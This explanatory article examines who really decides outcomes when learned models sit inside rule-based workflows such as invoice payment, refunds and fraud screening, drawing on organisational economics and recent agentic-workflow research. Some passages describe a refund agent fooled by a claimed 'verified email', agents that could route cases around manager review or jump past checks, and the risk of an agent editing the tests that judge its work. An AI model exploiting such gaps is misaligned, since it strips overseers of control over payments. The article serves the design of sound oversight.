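# Who Holds Final Authority When Learned Models Work Inside Rule-Based Workflows

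## What does final authority mean in an automated workflow?

Final authority in an automated workflow is the power to decide an outcome that takes effect without any later check. In these workflows, software runs steps in a set order under written rules. Companies and public agencies use them for many routine cases, such as supplier invoices, refund requests and benefit claims. Many workflows now include a learned model, a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. The outcome of a case may then depend on the rule, the model, the person who approves the case or the people who wrote the rules, and an organisation chart will not always show which.

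### The parts of the process

*Terminology & Glossary* (1999), published by the Workflow Management Coalition, an industry body, defines a workflow as the automation of all or part of a business process, in which documents, information or tasks pass between participants under procedural rules. The workflow engine is the software that passes them along. It opens a case when an invoice arrives, for example, and moves the case through its steps. It usually also keeps an event log, a time-stamped record of each step in each case.

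A rule is an explicit condition that people have written and that gives the same result for the same input, such as "if the amount exceeds $10,000, send the case to a manager." Learned models are more varied. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, separate models whose logic an expert can inspect, such as a simple regression that produces a risk score, from models too complex for that. Large language models belong to the second group, and they usually come from an outside company that trained them for no particular task. An agent is a language model that chooses its own next steps and acts through software tools. Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa (2026), in *Agentic Business Process Management Systems*, summarize its abilities as sensing, deciding and acting.

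A learned model is useful between fixed steps because it can turn varied input into the standard format that rules need. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, observed that automating one step of a process forces an organisation to standardise the steps before it, which in practice meant making people fill in forms. With a learned model, suppliers can instead keep sending invoices in whatever layout they like, and the model turns each one into the same few fields.

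### An invoice, step by step

Take a firm that pays its suppliers through a workflow of four steps:

1. A learned model reads the invoice, which arrives as a PDF, and fills in the supplier, the order number, the items and the amount.
2. A rule matches these details to the purchase order and the record of delivery. If the amounts differ by more than $10, the case stops and a clerk looks at it.
3. A rule sends any invoice over $10,000 to a manager.
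4. A rule pays.

Details that pass the match go into the firm's accounts. The accounts are the authoritative state, which is the record that later steps treat as settled. The match is an exit check, a test that a model's result must pass before it enters that record.

Commercial products already work much like this. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes software that monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the data, matches vendors and drafts the purchase document. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)*, a human supervisor can confirm or change the suggested details, depending on the configuration and the agent's confidence in its suggestions. The agent's confidence score therefore helps determine whether anyone reviews its work.

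### Five decision rights

A decision right is the power to propose, make, block or reverse a decision, or to change the rules for it. The invoice process divides these powers, so "Who decides?" is too broad a question.

| Decision right | Who or what holds it |
|---|---|
| Propose | The learned model, which puts forward a reading of the invoice |
| Make | The matching rule up to $10,000; the manager above that |
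| Block | The matching rule, when the gap exceeds $10; the manager, by refusing approval |
| Reverse | The accounts team, which can ask the supplier for the money back |
| Change the rules | The finance director, who sets the two limits, and the staff who configure the engine |

To override a rule or model is to replace its outcome with a different one. For example, a clerk who pays an invoice that failed the match overrides the rule. Some organisations don't allow overrides. Australia, for instance, barred staff from overriding an aged care algorithm. To escalate a case is to pass it to someone with more authority instead of deciding it, as step 3 does with every large invoice.

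The economists Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, split decisions inside organisations in this way, into initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. They argued that where the people who initiate and implement decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences, others should ratify and monitor. A learned model bears none of the consequences of a wrong payment, so their argument for a separate check clearly applies to it. Their list does not include changing the rules, because in their account the organisation's contracts fix who holds which power before any decision comes up. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI systems, also assigns authority action by action, but it includes changing an authorisation rule among the actions that somebody must have the authority to take.

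Final authority applies to individual facts more than to whole cases. For a $6,000 invoice, the matching rule settles the amount by comparing it with the order, and no later step checks it again. But suppose the model also reads the supplier's bank account number off the page, and the payment rule uses it. If neither the order nor the delivery record contains an account number, the match cannot catch a misreading, and no manager reviews an invoice this small. The model's reading then determines where the money goes, even though the model is formally allowed only to propose.

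### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gave economics its standard distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over what gets decided. A superior with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but she has reason to do so only if she knows something about the case herself. Otherwise, her best move is usually to approve what he proposes, since choosing blindly could turn out much worse.

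Their model makes this exact. A subordinate studies a set of possible projects and learns what each would yield with probability *e*. The superior learns the same with probability *E*, at a cost *g(E)* that climbs ever more steeply as she checks more thoroughly. Her preferred project is worth *B* to her. In the simplest version, *α* is the chance that the two of them prefer the same project, and the subordinate's favourite is worth nothing to her otherwise. Her expected payoff is

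*EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)*.

The first term covers the cases where she is informed and picks for herself. The second covers those where she is not, he is, and she signs. The best level of checking satisfies

*(1 − αe)B = g′(E)*,

where *g′(E)* is the cost of a little more checking. The left-hand side shrinks as *α* and *e* grow, so the better the proposals, the less it pays her to check them.

If a model takes the subordinate's place, it always has a proposal ready, so *e* = 1, and *α* becomes the share of its proposals that are right. Assuming for simplicity that checking costs *BE²*/2, the manager's best level of checking is *E* = 1 − *α*. When half the proposals are right, she informs herself in half the cases and catches half the errors. When 95% are right, she informs herself in 5% of cases and catches one error in twenty. The errors that get past her still fall, from 25 in every hundred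 cases to just under five, so her behavior is sensible, but it gives the model real authority over 95% of the cases she signs.

Other conditions in the theory have a similar effect. A superior who oversees too many matters loses effective control of them, and she reviews urgent decisions less carefully. Both conditions could easily arise in an accounts department at the end of the month.

Part of the theory does not carry over to software. In Aghion and Tirole's account, a subordinate works harder at finding good projects when his superior checks less, because he has less reason to fear that she will overrule him. They also show that a firm does best when its managers are somewhat overloaded, because subordinates can then believe that their managers will not interfere. An invoice model does not read more carefully when the manager checks less, so the firm saves her time and gives up some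 control without gaining any extra initiative.

### When advice settles the case

Suppose the model also recommends "pay" or "hold" on each invoice over $10,000, and the manager has followed every recommendation for a year. Whether the model has acquired real authority depends on what she did before she signed. She kept both formal and real authority if she studied each invoice and happened to agree, but only formal authority if she signed because of the recommendation. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates as one measure of real authority, but warn that subordinates may hold back proposals they expect to be rejected. The count has a further weakness here because it would be zero in either case.

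What the approver can see greatly affects how much authority they have. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify at once, from soft information, which is only a suggestion. A manager who sees the PDF beside the extracted fields has hard information about the reading, while one who sees only a supplier's name, a sum and a green button has soft information. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* sets a stricter standard, under which approval is substantive only when the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate.

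Office procedure can also give advice authority, regardless of the model's quality. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that recommends how to divide work. In one arrangement, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In another, the same recommendations become default assignments, and employees must justify any departure. Only the second arrangement gives the recommendations authority. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's theory to a less visible case, in which the system draws up the options. Managers may keep final approval and still lose real authority, because they choose only among the options they are given. The first example is hypothetical and the point about options is inferred from theory, so they show how advice can gain authority but not how often it does.

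### When reading settles which rule applies

A model can affect how a case is handled without giving any advice. In the invoice process, the model fills in the fields in the record, and the rules act on those fields.

Suppose a supplier sends one PDF that bills $12,000 for two orders of $6,000 each. If the model records one invoice, the amount exceeds the $10,000 limit and the case goes to the manager. If it records two, each matches its order, neither reaches the limit, and the firm pays both without anyone reviewing them. The model reads every figure correctly in both cases, but the number of invoices it records determines whether the approval rule applies.

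The match does catch cruder mistakes. If a model reads $12,000 as $1,200, the figure differs from the order by $10,800 and the case stops. This works because the order's figure comes from a source the model did not touch. Without a second source, the process accepts the model's reading.

The right to reverse a payment offers limited protection because using it costs money. Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who lets a subordinate act without prior approval but keeps the power to undo the result at a cost. She uses that power only when the loss exceeds the cost. If recovering a wrong payment takes $60 of staff time, the accounts team will sensibly leave a $40 error uncorrected.

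### Discretion moves to the designers

The table lists the power to change the rules last, but Bovens and Zouridis argue that the people who translate rules into software may have more influence over outcomes than anyone who handles a case. They studied two Dutch systems, student grants and traffic fines.

Dutch student grant officers once had wide discretion. Bovens and Zouridis report that one department head saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. They also report that a girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The ministry began to mechanise the work in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s, officers could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. They were still formally responsible for each assessment, but in practice they "merely pressed a button". After a new law in 1986,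 clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the application only if the student objected.

Bovens and Zouridis call these stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. At the last stage, staff no longer handle individual cases. They argue that discretion then moves to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who choose definitions, specify vague terms and link databases. For example, designers built a particular reading of the law on students' travel expenses into the grants algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected that reading.

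Whoever configures the engine makes many choices of this sort in the invoice process, and each choice applies to every case that follows. One is whether "over $10,000" includes tax. If it does, an invoice for $9,500 plus 20% tax goes to the manager instead of straight to payment. Another is whether the $10 tolerance applies to the whole invoice or to each line. Microsoft's *Set up Accounts payable invoice matching validation* lists four types of matching and calls line matching the most common. With a tolerance of $10 per line, an invoice with 40 lines could exceed its order by $400 and still pass.

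Bovens and Zouridis see gains as well as losses in the change. A computer cannot look out of the window to see who came by car, but they cite research by Groothuis and Svensson (2000) in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system supported the whole decision. Most errors arose where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggest that the screen-level arrangement, in which a person handles a partly automated decision, may be the worst of the three. That should worry anyone who regards the manager in step 3 as the main safeguard. However, their thesis covers large agencies that process routine cases under detailed law, and they leave open whether it extends to work such as teaching or policing.

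Bovens and Zouridis traced discretion to the designers who write rules into code. Designers who coded a tax definition made a choice that a court could find and strike down. But nobody chose how a learned model would read an invoice covering two orders, because that behaviour came out of training. With general-purpose models, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, much of that training happens at an outside provider, where the organisation using the model cannot fully inspect or control it. Some of the designers' discretion has therefore moved outside the organisation, and a new version of the model can change how the process treats a case without anyone at the firm changing a rule.

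### Human, rule-based and agentic execution

In a position paper, Dumas and colleagues distinguish three kinds of actor that can run a process: humans, rule-based systems and agents. Any of them can carry out a single activity. Separately, any of them can orchestrate the process, which means determining which activities happen and in what order. A detective, for example, may orchestrate an investigation while a rule-based system searches criminal records and an agent analyses digital evidence.

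The invoice process has rule-based orchestration because the engine fixes the four steps in advance. The reading model used in the first step follows no fixed rule and doesn't choose the next steps, so it is neither a rule-based system nor an agent in their sense. Dumas and colleagues classify an activity by its main actor, so they count an employee registering an invoice as manual execution even if a machine fills in the data. That is a reasonable description of formal authority, but an employee who accepts whatever the machine filled in has about as much real authority as the Dutch grant officers had in the early 1980s.

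Their division is most useful for orchestration. In an automated system, people have defined every decision beforehand, and an unforeseen case may force the process to halt or call for human input. In an autonomous system, agents manage the flow towards a goal within limits that managers set, and people step in only to prevent unwanted results. An agent orchestrating the firm's payments could skip the match for a supplier it had paid many times, unless one of those limits required the match.

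## How are decision rights divided between rules and a model?

A firm can instruct an agent never to pay an unmatched invoice, and the agent will usually comply. It can also build the payment software to block payment until the match succeeds, whether or not the agent complies. Designers combine rules and learned models in at least five ways, and who decides the outcome depends largely on which decisions the software itself enforces.

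### The engine calls a model for one step

In the basic invoice process, the matching rule or the manager determines whether to pay. The model determines only the facts that no later step checks, such as the bank account.

*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a general system of this kind built at Alibaba. An expert writes the procedure as ordinary code, sometimes starting from a model's draft. An engine runs the code, which calls a language model for limited tasks such as interpreting an error log, but the model never chooses the next step.

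Qiu and colleagues tested their system on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of travel requests that combine explicit demands, such as a budget, with unstated practical rules, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice. Their system met every requirement in 35.56% of plans. ATLAS, a Google system in which several agents plan and check each other in natural language, did so in 18.00% with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. ATLAS relies on the model to avoid repeating restaurants, and it repeated one 20 times in 1,000 tasks. In Qiu and colleagues' system, before the model chooses, the code removes every restaurant already used, so there were no repeats.

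Some of their other figures are hard to accept. They count 11 breaches of the practical rules, against 275 for ATLAS, yet only 54.44% of their plans satisfied all of those rules, so more than 450 plans in 1,000 must have broken at least one. In a fairer comparison on 100 tasks, the rival systems received the same rules as written instructions, and ATLAS scored 24.50 against 37.20 for their own system. The score should be the average of two satisfaction rates, but their system's rates in the main test average about 71. The comparison suggests that enforcing a rule works better than stating it, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. The advantage shrank to five points with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every model they tested is old by the standards of late 2026.

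A case from Alibaba's operations is more convincing, although it was not a controlled experiment. When a Java program runs out of memory, engineers copy its memory to a file for analysis. This freezes the server for a moment, so they should take it out of service first. About six times a quarter, a copy was made on a server still handling customers. Qiu and colleagues' code does not proceed until the server has left service, and the count fell to zero after it was introduced.

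### The model proposes and a check decides

Language models can give different answers to the same input, even under settings meant to prevent it. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, accept this variation and try to control how far it spreads. Their model, the Deterministic Envelope, has four parts:

*s⁻ → B → G → s⁺*

- The controlled input state, *s⁻*, is the accepted state from which the work starts. For an invoice, that is the PDF as received, the open orders and the supplier file.
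- The variation space, *B*, is the region in which the model may work as it likes. It can read the page twice, use tools or try several interpretations, and nothing it produces counts yet.
- The exit check, *G*, accepts or rejects the result.
- The successor state, *s⁺*, is the new authoritative state. Here, it is the accounts with the invoice entered.

Before the run, the designers record the prompt, the model version and the other settings. They also fix a projection, *π*, and a set of exit conditions, *C*, neither of which may change while the model works. The projection picks out the properties of any result *y* that later steps use. The check accepts a result exactly when these properties satisfy the exit conditions, written *π(y) ⊨ C*. Two results *y* and *y′* are process-equivalent when *π(y) = π(y′)*, even if they differ in other ways.

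For the invoice process, let *π* contain the number of invoices and each invoice's supplier number, order number, amount and bank account. Two readings of the same PDF might then compare as follows.

| One reading | Another reading | Equivalent? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Acme Ltd", "$6,000.00" | "ACME LIMITED", "6000 USD" | Yes: same supplier number and amount | The same payment |
| One invoice for $12,000 | Two invoices for $6,000 | No | The manager decides, or nobody does |
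| $6,000 | $6,008 | No | Both pass, but the firm pays $8 more |

The $6,008 reading passes because the order is for $6,000 and the match tolerates a gap of $10. An exit check therefore guarantees that an entry is admissible, but the same PDF can produce different entries, because the model determines the figure within the range the rule allows. Mandl and colleagues suggest ways to reduce this variation, including comparing several runs and moving calculations into fixed rules.

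In one example of the scheme, a coding agent must make a payment service reject invalid IBANs (international bank account numbers). Its work must meet seven exit conditions, including passing tests, using no unapproved software libraries and leaving the tests unchanged. One run meets them all. A second uses an unapproved library, so the check rejects it even though the code may work. A third arranges its code differently but also meets every condition, so it counts as equivalent to the first. The ban on changing the tests matters because an agent that could edit them would be setting the standard for its own work.

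### Where a check belongs

Mandl and colleagues place the check at the point where a difference between results could start to affect later steps as settled fact, or have an effect that is hard to undo. Checking after every model call would be wasteful, and checking only at the end of the process might be too late. The invoice model can therefore revise its reading any number of times, but the reading needs a check before it enters the accounts. If the model may also email suppliers while it works, each email needs a check before it goes out, because the later check cannot undo it.

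How strict the check should be depends on how easily someone can verify the result and reverse its effect. Applied to invoices, their scheme gives:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The amount in a draft entry: accept automatically if it matches | The cost category: accept, then review a sample |
| Irreversible | The bank account: compare it with the supplier file before paying | Whether a consultant did the work billed: ask a person, or use no model |

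By this criterion, the firm should check the bank account before step 4, which the basic process does not do. Each run should also leave a record of the input, the model's path, the results of the check and the accepted entry, so that an auditor doesn't have to rerun the model to see why the entry was accepted.

The scheme is conceptual. Mandl and colleagues have not measured whether placing checks this way improves a real process, and they have no general method for deriving *π* from a firm's requirements. They also leave open what happens when the exit check is a language model, whose verdict could also vary.

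### Identity checks in Salesforce's refund workflow

Salesforce, which sells customer-service software, offers an industry version of the same idea. In *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*, Mui describes a test of one of the company's early refund agents. An engineer typed "my very valid and very verified email", and the agent accepted the phrase as proof of identity and prepared the refund.

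Salesforce's Agent Graph represents a process as tasks joined by permitted transitions. In the refund workflow, the identity task comes before refund authorisation, and the case moves on only after a verification function returns success. The model talks to the customer but cannot declare the customer verified. Mui argues that the model should get as much room for interpretation at each step as that step can tolerate. It can be left almost entirely free to choose how to ask politely for an order number, but it should have no discretion over whether the customer is verified.

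According to Salesforce's guide for software architects, developers write in Agent Script, a language that mixes code with instructions for the model, and a compiler turns the script into an Agent Graph. Developers can attach a condition to each action. While the condition is false, the platform leaves that action out of the list of tools the model receives, so the model cannot call it. In the guide's bank-transfer example, the transfer action stays hidden until code has checked the account details, amount, transfer limit and balance. Salesforce warns developers never to let the model set the variable the condition depends on, since the outcome would then depend on the model again.

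The equivalent in the invoice process would be to give the agent a "pay" action only after the match succeeds. The matching rule would determine whether payment is possible, and the agent could decide only whether and when to pay.

This is a vendor's account of its own product, and neither Mui nor the guide reports how often wrong refunds went out before and after the change. According to the guide, checks placed after the model's reply can also fail silently, because the platform exits early and skips them if developers have marked an action's output for direct display. A gate is also no more reliable than the test it uses. If the verification function only looked up whether an email address was on file, anyone who knew a customer's email address could get through.

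### An agent chooses the steps within limits

In the arrangements described so far, people fix the main route in advance. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026), a manifesto by researchers from universities and industry, proposes giving agents more freedom. Under "framed autonomy", agents pursue goals and choose their own actions within a frame of rules and restrictions. An operational frame lists steps to carry out, while a normative frame states what an agent must or must not do.

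Take a late student assignment as an example. An operational frame could require the agent to look up the student, record the rejection and send an email. A normative frame could forbid deleting a rejected assignment without informing the student, which leaves the agent free to choose the order of the other steps. For invoices, the normative frame might forbid paying any unmatched invoice, or any invoice over $10,000 without the manager's approval. The agent could then write to a supplier about a missing order number, even though the fixed process has no step for that.

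Whether an agent has final authority over a payment depends on where its frame, the set of rules it must follow, is kept. Calvanese and colleagues describe a purchasing process in which staff and agents can create and pay orders only through a central system that enforces approval by two people. The system controls whether the payment goes through, while the agent chooses the steps leading up to it. If the frame exists only as text in the agent's instructions, the agent controls the payment as well as the steps. Their manifesto lists how to make agents follow their frames consistently as an open problem.

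De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management*, examine what an organisation could prove about such agents. They describe each agent by its strategy, a plan for what to do after any possible history of the case, and they study four problems:

- Realizability is whether any strategy guarantees the goals, whatever happens outside the agents' control.
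- Synthesis is the construction of such a strategy.
- Model checking establishes whether everything the agents are allowed to do satisfies some further requirement, such as every claim eventually receiving an answer.
- Guardrailing monitors a running case and raises an alarm once no permitted strategy could have produced the events so far. The agent's last move is then the breach, so the organisation knows which agent is responsible.

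In the worst case, the time needed to build a monitor with these guarantees grows doubly exponentially with the length *n* of the specification, roughly as 2 to the power of 2*ⁿ*. Once built, the monitor runs in time proportional only to the number of events it reads.

The guarantees also cover only what the specification forbids. In De Giacomo and colleagues' example, a traveller labels an expense claim as customer-facing or internal, and the process cannot verify the label. An expense handler assesses the documents for customer-facing claims, and a manager decides internal ones. If everyone pursues their own goal as well as they can, the traveller sends well-documented claims to the handler and poorly documented ones to the manager, who may still approve them. Both labels are permitted, so the choice triggers no alert. An invoice agent free to record one invoice or two could choose its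 approval route in the same way.

### Adding agents to an older workflow

Most firms already have a workflow engine and would rather not replace it. *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (Fournier and Limonad, 2026) presents CUGA FLO, a system that adds agents around an existing engine. The engine pauses at chosen points, sends an agent the case's state and history, and waits for a recommendation. The system has three kinds of agent. A task agent does the work of a step. A decision agent chooses a branch where the route divides, but only after a tool has evaluated the written condition. A flow agent can recommend changing the route itself, for example by jumping to another task, adding one or ending the case.

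Every agent works under a policy written in ordinary language. Fournier and Limonad acknowledge that they cannot guarantee an agent's reasoning will follow its policy, so they add a list of permitted and prohibited changes to the route. The software checks this list outside the model before it instructs the engine.

That list is the actual limit on the flow agent, and it restricts less than it appears to. In the loan-approval demonstration, it prohibits skipping the next task but permits jumping to any remaining task, which can have the same result. In the invoice process, a flow agent with that permission could jump from the reading to the payment, past both the match and the manager. The engine would execute every instruction correctly, but the agent would have decided the case. When the list does prohibit a recommendation, the software substitutes a default, such as continuing as normal,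 which is not always safe. If the agent recommends stopping a suspicious invoice and the list prohibits stopping, the process continues and the firm pays the invoice.

CUGA FLO also changes who can alter the rules. In a conventional workflow, a new kind of exception requires a new version of the process. In CUGA FLO, staff can edit a policy file at any time, and the change applies at once, even to cases already under way. This is convenient, but it means anyone who can edit the file can alter how the firm treats its invoices.

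### A model writes the procedure in advance

A firm can also have a language model write code and then remove the model from most of the daily work. In *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a model writes short functions of 20 to 50 lines inside tested templates. Each program must pass four stages before use: a security scan, a syntax and type check, an isolated trial run, and a comparison of its output with known correct answers. If a program fails, the model tries again. Once it passes, fixed code determines every step.

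Without calling a model at run time, this approach completed 96% of 400 tasks that required choosing a function and filling in its inputs. Writing the code used 9,600 tokens, the units of text that measure model use. The approach became cheaper than calling a model each time after about 17 transactions.

Invoices are harder because their layouts vary. On a set of 5,680 invoices, the fixed code still had to call a model to extract the fields, and it got 80.0% of key fields, such as the invoice number, date and total, exactly right. Using the model directly gave the same accuracy. Writing the procedure in advance therefore makes the sequence of steps predictable but doesn't make the extraction more reliable, so the firm still needs the match.

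Trooskens and colleagues say that Qiu and colleagues' Blueprint First involves a model in every step's decision, while their own system uses one only where a step requires understanding language. The difference seems smaller than that, because Blueprint First also puts routing in code, and its Java workflow calls a model only twice per incident. The two systems differ more clearly in how the procedure is written, since Qiu and colleagues start from an expert's knowledge and Trooskens and colleagues generate the code from a specification.

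Fixed code determines whether to pay an invoice, but the model that wrote the code may have decided what the rule means. If the specification gives the limit only as "over $10,000", the model must choose whether to include tax. Test invoices of $4,000 and $15,000 would pass under either interpretation, and the code would then apply the model's choice to every invoice near the limit. The model takes over some of the discretion that Bovens and Zouridis found among system designers, but its choice is visible in the code, where someone can find and correct it before the first payment.

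### Rules and scores in order of precedence

In payment-fraud screening, a learned model scores each transaction and the merchant writes rules that may use the score or ignore it. When the two disagree, the outcome depends on an order of precedence. Stripe's *Rules reference* sets out the order used by Radar, the fraud-screening product of the payments company Stripe:

1. Rules that request 3D Secure, an extra identity check by the card issuer, run first. They do not end the evaluation.
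2. Allow rules come next. A payment that matches one skips all the rules below.
3. Block rules reject a payment.
4. Review rules let the payment through and put it in a queue for a person to examine.

Stripe's example includes the rules "allow payments less than $10" and "block payments where the risk level is high". An $8 payment with a high risk level goes through because the allow rule comes first. A high score also doesn't block a payment here without a rule. Stripe's testing guide includes a card that always produces the highest risk level, and its payments are not blocked if the merchant has switched off the corresponding rule. Stripe also offers automatic controls that use AI to block payments, but according to Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*, these do not override a merchant's own rules. The merchant's rule-writer therefore has final authority within Radar, although the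 card issuer can still decline the payment.

Other providers divide the rights differently. Rapyd also gives allow rules priority, but a person must approve or decline each transaction under review within seven days. Stripe charges the customer before the review, so its reviewer can only reverse a completed payment. Under PayMongo's *Rules*, the merchant numbers the rules, and the first rule that matches decides the outcome. If "block high risk" is number 1 and "allow under $10" is number 2, the first rule blocks the same $8 payment.

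The same choice would arise in an invoice process with a fraud score. Suppose a criminal takes over a regular supplier's email account and sends an invoice with new bank details. If "allow regular suppliers" comes first, the firm pays no matter how high the score is. If "block high scores" comes first, the firm may avoid paying the criminal, but a wrongly high score will also block a legitimate payment to a regular supplier. Whoever sets the order decides which of these mistakes the firm will make more often.

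Credit decisions can work similarly. In Fournier and Limonad's loan demonstration, an agent scores each applicant from 0 to 1, and a rule approves scores above 0.6, or above 0.75 for loans over $50,000. One applicant scores 0.82 and passes, but a flow agent then routes the case to rejection because a separate policy places the applicant under a regulatory restriction. The flow agent acts only on approvals, so it cannot reverse a rejection. The policy identifies the applicant by number, so an ordinary lookup could have applied it without a model. The example is invented, so it doesn't show how often lenders override scores.

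### Should rules hold the final commit?

The final commit is the step that makes a result take effect, such as entering an invoice or sending the money. In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary code should control the whole sequence of steps, including the final commit. A language model samples each decision from a range of possible outputs, so any decision could be wrong. If it is right 99% of the time and a task needs 50 decisions, the chance that all are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A better model improves these odds, but a loop written in code runs the required number of times.

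The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one, so it probably overstates how often agents fail. Qi and colleagues do have some evidence for their design. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, their program completed 86.8% of tasks within 15 steps using Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the same model running its own loop completed 72.1% with up to 100 steps. The argument is strongest for the commit, because an agent that notices its mistake after the money has been sent may be unable to repair it.

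The main objection is that a check covers only the properties someone thought to specify. In the IBAN example, no test covers whether lowercase account numbers are valid, so one version of the code could accept them, another could reject them, and both would pass. Qiu and colleagues' results include a measured example. Their code dealt mainly with the unstated practical rules, and their system broke the travellers' explicit demands 336 times, compared with 265 for ATLAS. Errors that pass every check can then carry through many later steps, even if those steps work correctly.

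Defenders of checks have two replies. Mandl and colleagues say that designers need not specify everything in advance, because they can reuse the organisation's existing tests and policies and add a condition when they find a gap. Qiu and colleagues argue that checks make failures easier to find, because the process halts at a named step. When they removed one such check, the model received an empty memory file and invented a cause for the crash.

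The second reply works only for properties that have a check. Without one, a misreading goes through, and the firm learns of the gap when a supplier complains. That is a good reason to add conditions early for anything irreversible. It is not a reason to let the model commit instead, because the model's reading caused the error and the firm would also lose its check on the amount.

The other objection is that strict checks reduce flexibility, because they may reject the unforeseen cases that firms add models to handle. Calvanese and colleagues warn that overly rigid guardrails make an agent less able to adapt, and even Salesforce's guide says that an agent with overly tight boundaries is costly to maintain and handles real conversations badly. Qi and colleagues accept that open-ended research may suit an agent that runs its own process.

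They propose that in structured work the model can act freely within each step while code controls what follows. Mandl and colleagues' scheme allows more freedom, since the model may take any route to a result that passes the final check. For example, a supplier might offer 2% off for prompt payment and send an invoice for $5,880 against an order for $6,000. The $120 gap exceeds the tolerance, so the case stops. The firm could let the model explain the gap by pointing out the discount. A rule would still release the money, after confirming that the supplier's contract allows 2% and that the sum is right.

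However, someone has to write that rule, and another for the next kind of exception. This is worthwhile for a discount that appears every week, but for an exception that appears once a year, sending the case to a clerk is cheaper. The arrangement is hard to defend only where most cases are exceptions, because the check would send nearly everything to a person and the model would save little work beyond typing.

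## What do deployments and event logs show about who decides?

Few published AI workflow templates include a step where a person approves the model's work. Companies that run agents report much more human involvement, but this evidence is mostly self-reported by their developers. An event log could give a firm better evidence about its own process. Methods for analysing such logs are mature, but researchers have so far applied them to agents almost entirely in benchmarks and simulations.

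### From model to action in 6,003 templates

Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, analysed 6,003 public templates for n8n, an open-source platform where users build workflows by connecting boxes, called nodes, on a screen. Each node does one job, such as calling a language model, testing a condition or sending an email.

A template is a file that lists its nodes and connections, so they could trace its routes without running it. From each language-model node, they followed the connections forward for up to six steps, looking for a node that acts on an outside service, for example by sending a message or writing to a database. They then recorded what was between the model and the action.

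| Between the model and an external action | Templates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow logic, such as a condition or a parser | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Nothing | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No route from model to action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| A detected human approval | 167 | 2.78% |
| No traceable model node | 372 | 6.20% |

Each template gets only one label, though many have several routes. A template with human approval on at least one route goes in the human-approval group, even if another route emails customers directly. If no route has human approval, a template with workflow logic on at least one route goes in the logic group. The labels therefore tend to overstate how much control people and workflow logic have.

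Other features of the method may lead it to undercount human control. The detector counted a human approval only if it found a dedicated approval node or an explicit phrase such as "wait for approval", so it may have missed some. People can also keep control outside the workflow. For example, one template writes replies to incoming mail and saves them as drafts in Gmail, so someone still has to send them.

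Workflow logic can't always stop a model's mistake. The category includes parsers, which may only tidy the model's output, and conditions that simply act on it. If a model labels a refund request "valid" and a condition pays all valid requests, the condition can't stop a wrong payment. The match in the invoice process is different because it compares the model's figure with an order that the model did not write. Tang and colleagues do not separate these two kinds of logic, so the 41.80% is not the share of templates in which a rule could overrule the model.

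They also found built-in error handling in 1,829 of the 6,003 templates. By tracing each mechanism back to what it guarded, they could link it to a model's output in 684 templates, or 11% of the total. The most common settings retried a failed step or let the workflow continue after an error. These settings respond to technical failures, so they would not catch a model misreading $12,000 as $1,200, because $1,200 is still a valid number.

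One template tracks invoice payments. An employee uploads an invoice to Slack, software turns it into text, and Claude extracts the fields. Ordinary code then cleans up the result, removes duplicates and compares the invoice with existing records. In ambiguous cases, a person on Slack marks the invoice as paid or unpaid, or archives it. Tang and colleagues point out that the checks do not fully compare the extracted fields with the original invoice. A misreading of a new invoice could therefore go straight into the database if it looks valid.

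All these figures describe how workflows are designed, not how they are used. Many public templates are tutorials or demonstrations, and the files do not show how often anyone runs them or what a firm changes before using them. The 2.78% is best read as the share of authors who included an approval step in the templates they shared.

### What deployment teams report

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners about systems they had built. They did this between April and November 2025, and 86 of the practitioners surveyed described systems in production or pilot use.

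Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows, in which people set the sequence of tasks beforehand. One agent, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity, and then identifies risks. It completes each task on its own but cannot change the order. In the survey, 68% of systems ran at most 10 steps before a human intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five (60 respondents answered this question).

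The interviewed teams said they had limited their agents to make them reliable. At one company, an agent recommends how to deal with system failures, and engineers carry out the recommendations. Two other teams use a second model to score each answer. They send low-scoring answers to experts and check a random sample of the rest.

The whole invoice process has four steps, so an agent with a 10-step limit could read, match and pay an invoice before showing a person the result. Final authority depends on whether the person is involved before or after the payment, which a step count does not record.

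The sample probably favours careful teams. The researchers found the first interviewees through their professional network and publicised the survey partly at events for agent developers. They describe their results as qualitative evidence of how practitioners work and advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

### Why the two studies differ

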